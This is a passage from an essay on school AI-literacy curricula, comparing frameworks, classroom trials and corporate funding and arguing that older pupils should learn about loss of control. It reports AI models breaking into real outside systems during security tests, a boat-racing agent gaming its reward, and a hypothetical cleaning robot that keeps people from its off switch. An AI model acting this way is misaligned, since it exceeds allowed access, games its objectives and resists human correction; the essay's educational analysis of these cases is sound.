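This addresses a real confusion, since about half the American children in the SmartBot study said it could think for itself. It also gives pupils some protection from companion apps, whose designers profit from the impression that someone is there. However, the instruction that advanced pupils should focus on "programmed processes" could create a new error, because nobody programs a chatbot's answers step by step. Some of the Finnish pupils already believed that people install an AI system's knowledge in advance. Another competence, in which pupils compare fixed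 rules with learning from data, would help correct this.

### Autonomy, intention and general intelligence

The OECD and European Union take their definition of AI from the EU's AI Act, which describes an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with "varying levels of autonomy". A statement on machine learning also mentions varying autonomy. Pupils don't learn what the higher levels of autonomy look like. The glossary defines an AI agent as an advanced system that reasons, plans and carries out complex tasks autonomously in pursuit of broad goals, but no activity features one.

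According to the introduction, AI systems produce outputs that are statistically likely to achieve a goal or earn a reward, without consciousness, understanding or intention. A later statement adds that AI simulates emotions, ethical and critical thinking, grasp of context and originality, but has none of them. The glossary defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can match or exceed the versatility and competence of a well-educated adult, and notes that no such systems currently exist.

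Events in 2026 tested these claims, mostly after the board had approved the text. The claim about originality has held up worst. In November the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859, that he had found with Anthropic's AI, Claude (*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, Understanding AI, November 2026). Alpöge guided the approach, so this was not the work of AI alone, but he said that Claude far outpaced him near the end. It is hard to call AI unoriginal after that, unless originality is defined as something only humans can have.

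The glossary entry on AGI is easier to defend because it requires versatility as well as competence, a standard that a new result in one branch of mathematics does not meet. But the phrase "at present" will date quickly in a document meant to last. In *Why education systems need to anticipate the AGI revolution*, a piece on the OECD's own education blog, Fadel argues that school systems should already be preparing for AGI.

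Claims about intention are the hardest to judge. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) examined four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. Testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. The models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, but Anthropic found no attempt at concealment.

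*Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (Clark and Amodei, 2016) describes a program that OpenAI trained to play a boat-racing game by rewarding it for points instead of for finishing. The boat circled, hitting the same targets repeatedly. It never finished the race, but its average score was about 20% higher than that of human players.

Neither case proves that the system was conscious or that it meant to do wrong. If "intention" means a conscious purpose, the framework's claim still stands, but as a philosophical position that these cases cannot confirm. If it means steering towards a goal and getting around obstacles, o1-preview plainly did that. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that people often predict a machine best by treating it as if it had goals. For example, a chess player will play better against a computer by asking what it is trying to do with its queen.

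A pupil who learns that AI has no intentions may conclude that it does only what people want. The boat race is a counterexample, and the introduction's remark about goals and rewards explains it better, since the boat did exactly what earned it points. In the "AI thinks" activity, pupils could discuss which part, if any, of "The agent tried to get round the rule" is misleading, as it may well be the most accurate short description available.

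### What UNESCO and PISA would reward

UNESCO, the UN's education agency, published an AI competency framework for students in 2024. Its 12 competencies cover four strands (a human-centred mindset, ethics, techniques and system design) at three levels (understand, apply and create). The OECD and European Union cite it as an influence on their own framework. UNESCO's version comes slightly closer to addressing loss of control, because pupils at the first level should understand what it means for people to control AI and what could happen if they don't. But this competency is mainly about human rights and accountability, so a teacher could cover it with an example of a company that blames its software for a bad decision.

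The PISA assessment of Media and Artificial Intelligence Literacy, planned for 2029, is a test rather than a guide for lessons. The OECD released a first draft of its design in 2026, titled *Navigating an Evolving World*. According to the OECD and European Union, the assessment will measure how well students critically navigate digital media that AI increasingly shapes. The draft defines media literacy as the ability to access, understand, analyse and create media while thinking about their effects on people, institutions and society.

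Suppose an AI-generated video online shows a minister announcing that all schools will close. Under that definition, PISA would reward a student who looks for the source, finds none and decides not to share the video. The EU and OECD framework would also credit a student for explaining how AI produced it and whether making it was ethical. UNESCO's top levels would favour a student who could say who should be held accountable and design a tool to make such fakes easier to spot.

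Suppose a student explains why the highest-scoring plan for a cleaning robot includes keeping people away from its off switch. The explanation could get some credit under UNESCO's competency on human control. Under the EU and OECD framework, it might count as evaluating an AI system against test cases, if the teacher made that connection. It would probably get no credit in PISA. Governments follow PISA results closely, so a topic missing from the test will be harder to get into a crowded timetable.

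### Whether general lessons should cover loss of control

One argument for leaving human extinction out of the framework is that it covers children from the start of primary school, and a six-year-old can worry about extinction but can't do anything about it. By contrast, pupils can use what they learn about privacy settings and false information the same day. Another argument is that teachers would need to handle the subject well, and the OECD and European Union report that fewer than 40% of teachers in OECD school systems had received any training on AI in 2024.

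Another reason is that the drafters wanted knowledge that would stay valid as the technology changes. Forecasts of catastrophe depend on disputed judgements about future systems, so a lesson based on such a forecast could look foolish or complacent within a year. A framework that needs approval from many governments will also tend to include only what they can all accept.

The OECD and European Union name fears and misconceptions about AI as an obstacle to teaching it. Many Czech pupils already thought of robots or takeover when asked why AI might be dangerous, while hardly any seem to have mentioned unfair treatment. On this view, scarce lesson time should go to risks that children have not heard of, and more talk of takeover would strengthen ideas they got from films.

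Someone who favors including catastrophic risk could answer each of these points. Age is a good reason to leave it out of primary school, but the framework runs to the end of secondary school and already has an advanced level. Schools teach 16-year-olds about climate change and nuclear weapons, which students can't fix either. Many of these students will vote within two years, and governments are now debating how far to regulate advanced AI. The framework's statement on regulation does little to help these students, because it never explains what could go wrong if nobody checked the most capable systems.

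Durability is arguably a reason to include the mechanism. Today's chatbots will be obsolete in a few years, but a badly written scoring rule will cause the same trouble in their replacements. The cleaning robot exercise doesn't depend on a forecast.

A curriculum that never mentions loss of control leaves pupils to learn about it from films, which often get the cause wrong. If the school tells pupils only that AI has no intentions, they may decide that loss of control is fiction and then be unable to make sense of a real case such as the boat race.

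The two sides disagree partly about facts that a trial could settle. Researchers could randomly assign secondary classes to the robot exercise or a lesson on bias, then measure pupils' fear and understanding a few months later. If the robot exercise made pupils more anxious without helping them understand the problem better, the drafters' caution would look justified.

Separating loss of control from catastrophe resolves much of the disagreement. The arguments from age and uncertainty are strong against teaching young children that AI may end civilisation, but weak against showing older pupils how a system can follow its instructions and still resist correction. That lesson would not need a new domain in the framework. It would fit under the competence on evaluating AI systems, where advanced pupils already write their own criteria and propose improvements. Groups of pupils could each write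 a scoring rule, swap rules with another group and try to get full marks while doing the job badly.

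## The MIT middle school curriculum and other classroom trials

Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and Boston College have written and tested Developing AI Literacy (DAILy), a complete AI course for pupils aged about 10 to 14. The EU and OECD framework leaves most lesson planning to teachers, whereas DAILy supplies 22 lessons that take 30 hours, with bias as a theme in every topic. It is one of the few AI courses that researchers have tested against a comparison group in ordinary classrooms. Pupils learned some technical AI from it, but how it changed their view of AI's dangers is much less clear.

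### The American guidelines

Many American AI lessons are based on AI4K12's five big ideas. The fifth, societal impact, was the last to get a chart of what pupils should learn at each age. Touretzky (2022) announced the chart in *finally released*, a message to a mailing list. The table gives examples from the chart, AI4K12's *Draft Big Idea 5* (2022).

| Grades | Unequal effects | Trust and regulation | Jobs |
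|---|---|---|---|
| K-2 | A computer's decision can suit most people and harm others | Nothing at this age | Describe jobs that technology has ended |
| 3-5 | Speech recognition can work poorly for people with accents | Find the flaws that give away a deepfake | Describe how AI will change a job |
| 6-8 | Designers' goals can conflict with users' interests | Criticise the use of AI for surveillance | Predict a new type of job |
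| 9-12 | A health program can direct less care to people with poor insurance | Evaluate proposed AI regulations | Investigate the skills that AI-related careers need |

For the youngest pupils, the chart suggests discussing how to share ten sweets among 15 children. The oldest can write to an elected official about an AI issue, which is closer to politics than any activity in the EU and OECD framework.

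The chart does not mention loss of control or catastrophic risk, and one of its statements, that pupils should understand that designers' choices determine how AI systems behave, would make loss of control harder to explain. The principle is good for deciding who is responsible but misleading about causes. For example, the people who trained the boat-racing program chose to reward points, but the boat went round in circles, which none of them had chosen.

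In February 2025, AI4K12 and the Computer Science Teachers Association (CSTA) brought about 40 teachers, researchers and curriculum writers to Carnegie Mellon University to decide what every pupil should learn about AI. The meeting led to CSTA and AI4K12's *AI Learning Priorities for All K-12 Students* (2025), which will inform CSTA's new national standards. Its learning outcomes cover bias, privacy, intellectual property, deepfakes, job loss, national security and environmental damage.

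The introduction also mentions "existential risks posed by AI agents" as one of the issues that recent advances have raised, but no learning outcome covers them. Neither do the recommendations for updating the fifth big idea, which are to add more on intellectual property, bias, regulation and the environment. In the closest outcome, high school students analyse the risks of full automation and compare it with a "human-in-the-loop" approach. The glossary explains that people in such a system guide it and make sure its actions are reasonable, which assumes that they can.

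Lack of time explains some of the omissions. CSTA and AI4K12 expected primary schools to have 20 to 40 hours a year for all of computer science, and middle and high schools to have one year-long course each, so they marked the outcomes that matter most. These include ethical evaluation and effects on society, but not environmental impact.

They also checked 15 sets of teaching materials against the older AI4K12 guidelines. Bias in datasets was the most widely covered topic at any age, with six of the 15 covering it in grades 6 to 8 (ages 11 to 14). Only one covered trust and responsibility in high school, the part of the chart that includes regulation. Participants sent in their own organisations' materials, so the sample is weak evidence about American schools in general, but it suggests that even specialists in AI education have written far more about biased data than about regulation.

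### How DAILy's lessons fit together

*An Effectiveness Study of Teacher-Led AI Literacy Curriculum in K-12 Classrooms* (Zhang, Lee and Moore, 2024) lists five technical topics in DAILy: a general introduction, logic systems, supervised learning, neural networks and generative adversarial networks. In supervised learning, a program learns from examples that people have labelled. Generative adversarial networks are an older way of making fake pictures, in which one network produces images and another is trained to spot the fakes.

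In each topic, pupils learn how the technology works, look for bias in it and discuss whom it could harm. In the career lessons that follow, they discuss which jobs AI may change or create, and plan the steps to a job they would like, including the education it requires.

The ethics lessons follow their own sequence, which Zhang, Lee and colleagues (2023) describe in *Ethics in Artificial Intelligence Education*. Pupils begin by writing an algorithm for making the "best" peanut butter and jelly sandwich, then imagine what a parent, a child and a dentist would each mean by "best". A dentist might leave out the jelly. Before anyone mentions a computer, pupils see that the instructions depend on whose priorities they serve.

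Pupils next look for bias in tools they know, such as Google's image search, and discuss whom it may affect. They then study real cases in which facial recognition harmed job applicants or misled the police, along with the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of principles from the White House. After that, they train a program on unbalanced data and play games about how deepfakes and misinformation spread. Each ethics lesson follows the technical lesson it depends on, so pupils already know how a program learns from examples when they ask why it fails for some people.

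For the final project, pupils redesign YouTube's recommendation system. They criticise the existing one, identify people its designers may have overlooked and plan improvements. AI4K12 suggests a similar exercise called an ethical matrix, in which pupils list everyone with a stake in a system and what each values. For YouTube, viewers may want something interesting, advertisers want attention, and parents want their children to go to bed.

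The YouTube project is the part of DAILy that comes closest to the topic of loss of control. A system that recommends whatever keeps people watching has the same flaw as the cleaning robot that tips out its bin, because both are scored on a stand-in for what people want. DAILy treats this as a question of whose interests the designers served. A teacher could also ask whether the system might still go wrong if its designers cared only about the viewers' interests.

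MIT has used the same mix of technical and ethical lessons elsewhere. *AI + Ethics Curricula for Middle School Youth* (Williams, Ali and colleagues, 2022) describes three online courses, *Creative AI*, *Dancing with AI* and *How to Train Your Robot*. In summer 2020, MIT trained teachers from across the US to help teach these courses to pupils from their own schools.

### Training a program on unbalanced data

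For the exercise on unbalanced data, pupils use Teachable Machine, a free Google website for training image classifiers without writing code. DAILy pupils train a classifier on faces, test it for bias and see whether more data helps. Then they choose a change to the dataset, justify it and try it out.

Suppose a class trains the program on 90 pictures of cats and ten of dogs, and all ten dogs are small and white. When the class tests it on 20 new cats and 20 new dogs of many breeds, it gets 19 cats and 11 dogs right, or 30 out of 40. Students who looked only at the overall score of 75% would miss that the program scored 95% on cats and 55% on dogs.

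A badly chosen test would hide even more. If the test pictures had the same mix as the training pictures, nine cats to every dog, the same program would score 91%, only one point more than a program that answered "cat" every time.

The class now doubles the data to 180 cats and 20 dogs, but the new dogs are also small and white. The program gets 12 dogs right instead of 11, because the extra pictures contain almost nothing new. Finally, the class starts again with 50 cats and 50 dogs of different breeds, and the program gets 18 cats and 17 dogs right. It is now much better with dogs and slightly worse with cats. Pupils can discuss whether they would accept that trade if the pictures were of people.

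One pupil who did the DAILy exercise concluded that a larger dataset makes a better AI. The researchers note that this is only partly right, and the step in which the class doubles its data shows why. Another pupil described a better method in an interview. To build a program that recognises crayon colours, the pupil would collect many colours, test the program on randomly chosen crayons, and add more examples of any colour it got wrong.

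However, balanced data does not fix every kind of bias. In AI4K12's health example, a program uses patients' medical spending to estimate how ill they are. Of two equally ill patients, it ranks one who has good insurance and has spent $10,000 as sicker than one who has spent $4,000. Adding more poor patients to the data would not help, because the program may already be predicting spending perfectly. The bias comes from the designers' choice to use spending as a measure of illness.

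People also disagree about what a fair result would be. Suppose a bank knows exactly who would repay a loan, and 50% of applicants from one group would, compared with 20% from another. If it lends to everyone who would repay and no one else, its approval rates will also be 50% and 20%. To approve equal shares of both groups, it must turn away people who would repay or lend to people who would not. According to the glossary in the 2025 priorities, definitions of fairness conflict, so no algorithm can be fair in every sense. Students who only rebalance a dataset in class could easily miss this and conclude that unfairness is just a technical problem for engineers to fix.

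### What the DAILy evaluations found

The first published evaluation covered 31 middle school pupils in an online workshop during the Covid pandemic. According to Gu and Ericson, 87% of them came from groups underrepresented in science and technology. Lee, Ali and colleagues (2021), in *Developing Middle School Students’ AI Literacy*, reported significant gains in pupils' understanding of AI, knowledge of bias and ability to adapt to jobs that involve AI. But the workshop had no comparison group, and the course's developers also taught it.

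Schoolteachers taught the next 58 pupils in two online camps that ran for three hours a day over two weeks. The researchers watched the sessions and interviewed pupils at the end. Some pupils said they had thought of Google as objective but no longer did. The interviews show that these pupils understood the point about bias, but not how many others did or whether anyone remembered it a month later.

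The strongest trial took place in two teachers' technology classes. Zhang, Lee and Moore compared 89 pupils who took DAILy in 2022–23 with 69 pupils whom the same teachers had taught the year before, without AI lessons. Both groups took a multiple-choice test of AI concepts and an attitude survey, before and after. They started at about the same level on the test, but DAILy pupils finished with an average of 64% correct and the comparison pupils with 56%.

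The paper gives effect sizes of 0.88 for DAILy pupils and 0.28 for the others. These appear to be each group's improvement in standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores are spread). The gap between the two groups at the end was about 0.6 standard deviations. That is still a good result for a school course, but the 0.88 makes it look larger.

On the attitude survey, DAILy pupils gained more than the comparison group in seeing AI as relevant to their lives, awareness of how it affects careers, and confidence that they could adapt to changes at work. None of the survey's five scales measured whether pupils wanted a career in AI. Interest in AI fell slightly among DAILy pupils, from 3.45 to 3.31 out of 5, though this could be due to chance.

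One teacher thought the pupils' investigation of bias had "opened their eyes" but that many disliked what they found and felt offended. The researchers suspect that this lowered the pupils' enthusiasm, and the teachers suggested adding more examples of how AI can benefit people. But if the course was meant to produce critical citizens, and pupils liked AI less because they understood it better, the drop does not need fixing.

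The survey also measured anxiety about AI, which few classroom studies do. The paper reports that DAILy pupils made greater "gains" in anxiety but doesn't explain whether they became more or less anxious. Its summary mentions more positive attitudes, which suggests they became less anxious, but the result is too ambiguous to count as evidence either way.

The comparison has two weaknesses. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so AI was in the news for most of the DAILy pupils' school year but not the comparison pupils'. This could easily have changed how relevant AI seemed to them. The DAILy group was also older, with 43% in eighth grade compared with 12% of the comparison group, and eighth-graders made the largest gains in career confidence.

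The knowledge gains are more likely to have come from the curriculum, because DAILy pupils did better than the comparison group on topics such as supervised learning, which few children would pick up from the news. The comparison group did at least as well on questions about the different kinds of AI and their uses.

The researchers did not retest the pupils later. They also did not report a separate score for ethics or bias, since every section of the knowledge test was technical. The best evaluation of a course built around bias therefore does not show whether pupils became better at recognising it.

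### Day of AI and two experiments

MIT's later programme, Day of AI, offers schools free lessons that can fit into a single day. Its Australian branch is a charity that relies on donations and corporate partners. In the workshops that Bergh and colleagues evaluated, all pupils had lessons on how AI works and on its ethics. They then had either two lessons on safety and misinformation or one on careers, depending on their school's schedule. The safety lesson covered deepfakes, misinformation and personal data, but not loss of control.

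Students rated their understanding of AI bias clearly higher after the workshops than before. Their belief that AI would have a positive effect on society hardly changed, and the small difference could be chance. Interest in AI careers rose slightly, but the rise cannot be attributed to the careers lesson because the evaluation pooled students who had taken it with those who had not. The evaluation also had no comparison group or follow-up.

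*Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, the school trial of a chatbot workshop, was not designed to measure fear or career plans. It began with 162 students in grades 8 and 9 and ended with 116, of whom 76 had attended the workshop and 40 had not. The researchers dropped 19 students for not finishing all six exercises. If the workshop changed how likely struggling students were to finish, these exclusions would distort the comparison.

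An experiment with adults shows why a comparison group matters so much when measuring attitudes. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) studied 313 Americans recruited online. Some role-played a large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, going through its training. Others did a different activity. The role-play group ended with higher AI literacy scores, 55.2 against 51.4, a gap of nearly 0.6 standard deviations.

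Trust in AI fell by 0.43 points in the role-play group (from 5.13 to 4.70) and by 0.37 points in the other group (from 4.91 to 4.54), so the role-play itself can account for very little of the drop. A before-and-after survey of the role-play group alone would not have shown this. The researchers suggest that trust fell in both groups because both activities discussed AI's limitations. If they are right, a brief mention of AI's faults may lower trust about as much as an elaborate exercise does. The participants were paid adults, though, and children may react differently.

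None of the school studies randomly assigned pupils or classes. Their results are enough to show that a long course can teach children some technical concepts, but they give schools very little evidence about worry, trust or career choice.

### What researchers seldom measure

Lessons about AI's harms are more common than tests of what pupils learn from them. Gu and Ericson found that most full AI courses for schools teach the technology first and then use it to explain AI's effects on society. These courses almost always encourage criticism. But in *Cultivating Tomorrow's Innovators*, Bosarge (2024) narrowed 1,943 search results to 16 studies of AI literacy in high schools and identified the integration of ethics as a gap.

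At the 2025 meeting, participants ranked support for teachers as the top priority for research. They ranked the effect of AI lessons on students, and how to assess them, much lower. Bergh and colleagues add that researchers have not yet agreed on a standard test of AI literacy, which makes courses hard to compare.

Some of what bias lessons teach would be easy to test, for example by showing pupils a new dataset and asking who is missing from it. Testing whether a lesson makes pupils' trust more accurate is harder. After a good lesson, pupils should trust a face recognition program less if its makers tested it on only one group, and more if they tested it thoroughly. A survey that asks how much pupils trust "AI" would not measure this, and a lesson that made them suspicious of everything would score just as well.

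### The case for a justice-centred curriculum

The Kapor Foundation, a charity in Oakland, California, wants pupils to examine AI in terms of racial and social justice. According to a summary by CSTA and AI4K12, the foundation's guide for schools, *Responsible AI and Tech Justice*, gives pupils questions to ask of any AI system, including one about the good and bad consequences of using AI for personal convenience.

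The main argument for this approach is that AI is already harming people, often those who had no say in its design. A lesson can discuss a false match that led police to the wrong person without having to predict future technology. Such cases may also matter to pupils personally. In the DAILy classroom study, 84% of those who took the course came from racial and ethnic minorities.

A justice-centred lesson can also cover questions that remain even when a face recognition program is equally accurate for all groups, such as who profits from it and whether people can refuse to be scanned. An engineer might consider the bias problem solved at that point, but in this kind of lesson it is still a matter for citizens to debate.

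Critics can object that this narrows risk to unfairness, because some dangers would remain even if AI treated everyone alike. A companion chatbot that made all its users equally dependent on it would not discriminate against anyone. The cleaning robot keeps people away from its off switch regardless of who they are, and a pandemic that someone created with AI's help could kill people in every group. Pupils who have learned only to ask which group is treated worse would have little to say about these dangers.

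Supporters could reply that justice is about power as well as equal treatment. A company that builds a system nobody can reliably switch off imposes a risk on billions of people who never agreed to it, and that is a question of justice. This is a strong answer on governance, but it does not address the technical problem, because a fair-minded and representative team could still write a scoring rule that goes wrong. Pupils would still need something like the cleaning robot exercise to understand that.

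Some specialists at the 2025 meeting thought the priorities were too technical, while others thought they emphasized ethics too much for a computer science course. CSTA and AI4K12 expect current political trends to make it particularly hard to spread AI education that focuses on equity.

### What teachers feel able to teach

In survey results published by CSTA, 70% of American computer science teachers said they taught AI, but only 42% felt equipped to. If the same teachers answered both questions, at least 28% were teaching it without feeling equipped. Confidence was lowest in elementary schools (34%), followed by middle schools (44%) and high schools (46%). Teachers of other subjects are probably less confident than computer science teachers.

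The harms of AI seem especially difficult to teach. The organisers of the 2025 meeting asked participants, who specialised in AI education, which AI content they found most challenging. The most common answers were ethics and societal impact, along with anything that needed strong mathematics. Participants also thought that AI4K12's goals for grades 6 to 8 might suit high schools better, and that teachers new to AI might have to start at that level themselves.

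Lessons on bias can upset the pupils they describe. Code.org's advice to teachers would have suited the DAILy class in which pupils felt offended. It recommends assuming that someone in the room belongs to the group under discussion, treating real cases as history rather than opinion, and showing solutions as well as problems.

DAILy's two classroom teachers, both experienced technology teachers who had never taught AI, had a great deal of help. They spent 20 hours in an online book club, where they tried out the activities as learners, and another 30 hours teaching the course at a summer camp with colleagues. During the school year, they met online every month. One taught DAILy every day for two and a half months, and the other taught it once a week for five months. The daily class scored higher at the end (68% against 61%), but each schedule had only one teacher, so the difference may be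 due to the teachers. The weekly teacher reported that pupils kept forgetting the previous lesson, so she had to repeat much of it.

The US National Science Foundation funded this study and the 2025 priorities. DP World, a ports company based in Dubai, funded *Understanding Teacher Perspectives and Experiences after Deployment of AI Literacy Curriculum* (2023), a study of middle school teachers who had taught an AI course. Two ordinary teachers taught the technical material successfully with outside money and 50 hours of preparation, but few schools could offer every teacher that much training for a 30-hour course.

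## Experience AI and the company money behind school materials

Technology companies pay for some of the AI lessons and teacher training that schools cannot afford. One of the most widely distributed courses is Experience AI, for pupils aged 11 to 14. The Raspberry Pi Foundation, a British computing charity, makes it with Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. The course includes three sessions on "AI safety", but they cover privacy, false information and responsible use, not how to keep control of AI systems.

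### What Experience AI teaches

The first lessons came out in April 2023. The original unit had six lessons, according to the Raspberry Pi Foundation's *Experience AI*, a post about the research behind the course. Pupils start with the difference between a program that follows fixed rules and one that learns from data. The lesson "Bias in, bias out" resembles DAILy's exercise on unbalanced data, but uses pictures of apples and tomatoes. Later, pupils build and test their own model and write a "model card" that explains it. The unit ends with careers, and pupils hear from AI researchers at DeepMind.

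By September 2026 the Raspberry Pi Foundation had labelled this unit "legacy". Its *Experience AI resources* page now leads with a four-lesson module called *Understanding AI* and a follow-up on solving problems with AI tools. The page also offers themed sets on the environment, critical thinking, ethics and safety.

The writers avoid words and pictures that suggest AI has feelings or intentions, because they want pupils to understand that people design AI applications and decide how to use them. Like the similar statement in AI4K12's chart, this idea explains who is responsible for what AI does better than it explains what causes AI to do it.

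### Reach and learning

In 2024 the Raspberry Pi Foundation announced a $10 million grant from Google.org, Google's philanthropic arm, in *Experience AI expands to reach over 2 million students*. The foundation later announced two smaller grants in *Bringing AI education to 1.25 million students across Latin America* and *Supporting AI education for 150,000 learners in Aotearoa New Zealand and Australia*. The figures in the last two columns of the table are calculated by division.

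| Region | Grant | Teachers to train | Students to reach | Cost per student | Students per teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Europe, Middle East and Africa | $10 million | Not stated | 2 million | $5.00 | – |
| Latin America | $4.6 million | 24,000 | 1.25 million | $3.68 | 52 |
| Australia and New Zealand | $1.2 million | 5,000 | 150,000 | $8.00 | 30 |

The three grants total $15.8 million. DeepMind also paid for the course's early expansion, and other backers, including the Broadcom and Infosys foundations, have since joined.

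The Raspberry Pi Foundation's *Experience AI Global impact report* (2026) reports 700,000 downloads and more than 30,000 trained educators, who "can reach" an estimated 2.9 million young people. That is about 97 students per educator. A secondary teacher with four classes might well see that many, but the estimate holds only if teachers use the lessons with all their students. The same educators would reach 900,000 at the 30 students per teacher planned for Australia and New Zealand. The total also includes countries outside the $10 million grant, so it doesn't show whether that grant met its target.

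Such estimates can easily be repeated as facts. Google (2025) wrote that the programme "has reached" over 2 million students. In 2024 the charity itself gave a figure of 750,000 young people when it announced the grant, then about a week later gave a figure of "over 630,000", based on teachers' estimates.

The evidence on learning consists of students' and educators' opinions. In a survey of 23,985 students, 89% agreed that they better understood what AI and machine learning are, and 87% agreed that they knew more about AI's benefits and risks. A student who had learned only about the benefits could truthfully agree with the second statement. The survey covered under 1% of the 2.9 million, and the report has no comparison group. Nearly 17,000 educators gave their views after training, but only 1,104 answered the later question about whether their students' knowledge of AI concepts had increased.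 Of those, 90% said it had.

None of these figures comes from a test of what pupils know. The charity says it is trying out a way to collect assessment data, which would be a real advance. Until it publishes some, DAILy has much better evidence of learning, even though its data cover only 158 pupils and Experience AI's cover millions.

The only evidence on students' fears and career plans is anecdotal. In the Raspberry Pi Foundation's *Impact of Experience AI*, a Malaysian student says the course "changed my mindset that AI is going to take over the world". An English student who had no career in mind says they would now probably consider one in AI. The charity chose these quotations, so they don't show how common either reaction was. The Malaysian student's change of mind would be a clear gain in understanding if they had given up a certainty inspired by films, but not if they now think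 that loss of control is impossible.

### The three "AI safety" sessions

The Raspberry Pi Foundation's *Educator guide* to the sessions is for teachers with no technical background. Each session starts with a video, followed by a discussion or activities that need no computer. Teachers also get advice on ground rules and on what to do if a pupil reveals something worrying.

In the session on personal data, pupils learn how recommendation systems use information about them. They then investigate a fictional social network and its terms and conditions to find out how it uses and shares data. In another game, they pitch an AI product to an imaginary investor and must explain how it would handle data ethically. Discussion questions include why personal data is valuable to companies and how often pupils read the terms before signing up to an app.

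In the media session on false information, pupils look at fictional posts and decide whether to share, double-check or ignore each one. They also identify where they usually get information and judge how likely those sources are to use generative AI. The video presents misinformation as an old problem that AI did not create, and includes examples of AI being used to fight it.

To learn responsible use, pupils discuss the risks of treating AI as a thinking, feeling being and write their own principles for using AI tools. In an escape-room game, teams compete to join a fictional company called CheckAI by solving puzzles about transparency, accountability and fairness. One discussion question is how someone would feel if they found their own image in AI-generated content. This question is closer to the problem of fake pictures of classmates than any activity in the EU and OECD framework.

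Seven of the guide's 13 discussion questions are about what pupils or other users do, such as what data they are willing to provide. Two are about companies, one on the value of data and the other on the safeguards that providers of AI tools should put in place. The other four are about misinformation or people who appear in AI-generated images. However, every session has an objective about the fairness, transparency and accountability that pupils should expect from AI applications or platforms, so pupils who meet the objectives will have thought about companies' duties as well as their own.

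The session outlines include no way to enforce those duties. None mentions a law or a regulator, and most of the companies in the activities are fictional. DAILy pupils, by contrast, looked for bias in Google's image search and redesigned YouTube's recommendations. A lesson about an invented company works in any country and doesn't go out of date when a firm changes its policy. But it also means a class can complete the sessions without examining the record of any real AI company, including the one that paid for them.

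### What else "AI safety" means

The Raspberry Pi Foundation's *Helping young people navigate AI safely* introduces the sessions with a definition of AI safety from the UK government's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). The definition covers deliberate and accidental harm from AI, whether to one person or the whole world. It would include an app that leaks a child's address and an AI system that helps someone create a pandemic. The sessions deal almost entirely with problems like the leaked address.

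Safety researchers at AI laboratories mostly try to stop models from helping people build weapons or attack computer systems, and from pursuing goals that nobody intended. The September 2025 version of DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* covers models that might interfere with people's ability to direct, change or shut them down, which is the cleaning robot's problem on a larger scale.

The video for the media session, which DeepMind helped to develop, describes generative AI as "just another type of software" without motives of its own. This doesn't necessarily contradict the framework, since the cleaning robot had no motives either. But a 12-year-old who has seen only the video could reasonably conclude that DeepMind's safety researchers have nothing to worry about.

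Child-protection researchers use the term in another sense, to mean protecting young people from harm by AI products. *Systemization of Knowledge (SoK)* (Saha, Yu and Wang, 2026) reviewed 100 studies in this field, covering dependence on companion chatbots, fake sexual images, surveillance and unfair automated decisions. It matched each risk with the measures researchers had suggested against it, producing 80 pairings. Half of the measures had only been proposed for the risk they were paired with. Researchers had evaluated 14 of the pairings (18%), often testing technical accuracy rather than whether children were better protected.

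The review gives a reason for caution about lessons like the one on personal data. Privacy activities improved young people's knowledge and the precautions they said they took, but the research did not establish that the activities reduced harm. A pupil may learn not to type her address into a chatbot but still have no say over what a company does with her conversations.

Saha and colleagues found no studies of young people that proposed changes to model alignment, or how well a model's behaviour matches what people intend. They conclude that researchers who study children do not try to change the model, while "the community that shapes the model does not study children". Their evidence supports only the first claim. They searched eight outlets, mostly in human-computer interaction and security, and 71 of the 100 papers came from a single conference. Alignment researchers could have published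 work on children at machine-learning conferences, which Saha and colleagues did not search.

A school could truthfully report that it teaches AI safety, and its students could truthfully tell pollsters that a teacher has discussed how to use AI safely, even if their class had done the Experience AI sessions and never discussed loss of control.

### Company money in American schools

In July 2025 the American Federation of Teachers (AFT), a union with 1.8 million members, announced a National Academy for AI Instruction. Chalkbeat's *National AI training hub for educators to open* (2025) reports that the academy has a budget of $23 million and plans to train more than 400,000 educators for free. Microsoft's share was $12.5 million and Anthropic's was $500,000. OpenAI promised $10 million, including $2 million in technical support, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and the American Federation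 of Teachers*.

The budget comes to less than $58 per educator over five years. That could pay for webinars and short courses, but hardly for the kind of preparation DAILy's teachers had. Some of the help consists of the companies' own products. OpenAI offers course developers early access to its education tools, credits for building classroom software, and help connecting AI tools to schools' systems. The academy therefore mainly trains teachers to use AI rather than to teach pupils about its dangers.

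By May 2026 the union had become much more critical of the industry. *Teachers’ Union’s AI Plan Seeks ‘Big Tech Tax,’ Elementary Screen Bans* (Sparks, 2026) reports that the union's president, Randi Weingarten, called for bans on AI tools for elementary school pupils and companion chatbots for under-16s. Weingarten said the academy's funders had "kept their promises" not to influence its training, but had been slow to accept its privacy and safety standards because they would have to change their products. In its plan, the union also asked the federal government to develop teacher training independent of AI developers.

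Two of the funders have since signed agreements. According to Merod (2026), in *Teachers unions announce AI safety agreement with Microsoft*, Microsoft agreed in September 2026 to a legally enforceable standard, open to all school districts from 1 November. Anthropic followed on 9 November with an agreement that the AFT (2026) says will be enforceable in thousands of schools.

The National Academy for AI Instruction's *AI Safety & Privacy Standard for Schools* (2026) runs for two years at a time. It bars companies from training AI on anything that students or teachers type or upload, with a narrow exception for safety and security. This protects pupils more directly than asking them to read the terms and conditions. It also addresses the reuse of children's data for other purposes, which Saha and colleagues single out as a risk for which nobody had proposed a remedy. But the standard covers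 only products designed mainly for education and used under an agreement with a school or district, so it doesn't protect a pupil who does her homework with an ordinary chatbot on her own account.

The federal government has encouraged company support too. President Trump's executive order of 23 April 2025, *Advancing Artificial Intelligence Education for American Youth*, set up a White House task force and told it to seek partnerships with companies, charities and universities to produce AI lessons for schools. By the end of June, more than 60 companies and other organisations had signed a four-year pledge to support AI education. They could choose what to contribute, including grants, lesson materials, software and staff time. A company can therefore keep its pledge by giving pupils its own product, and the number of signatures is a poor guide to how much money schools will get.

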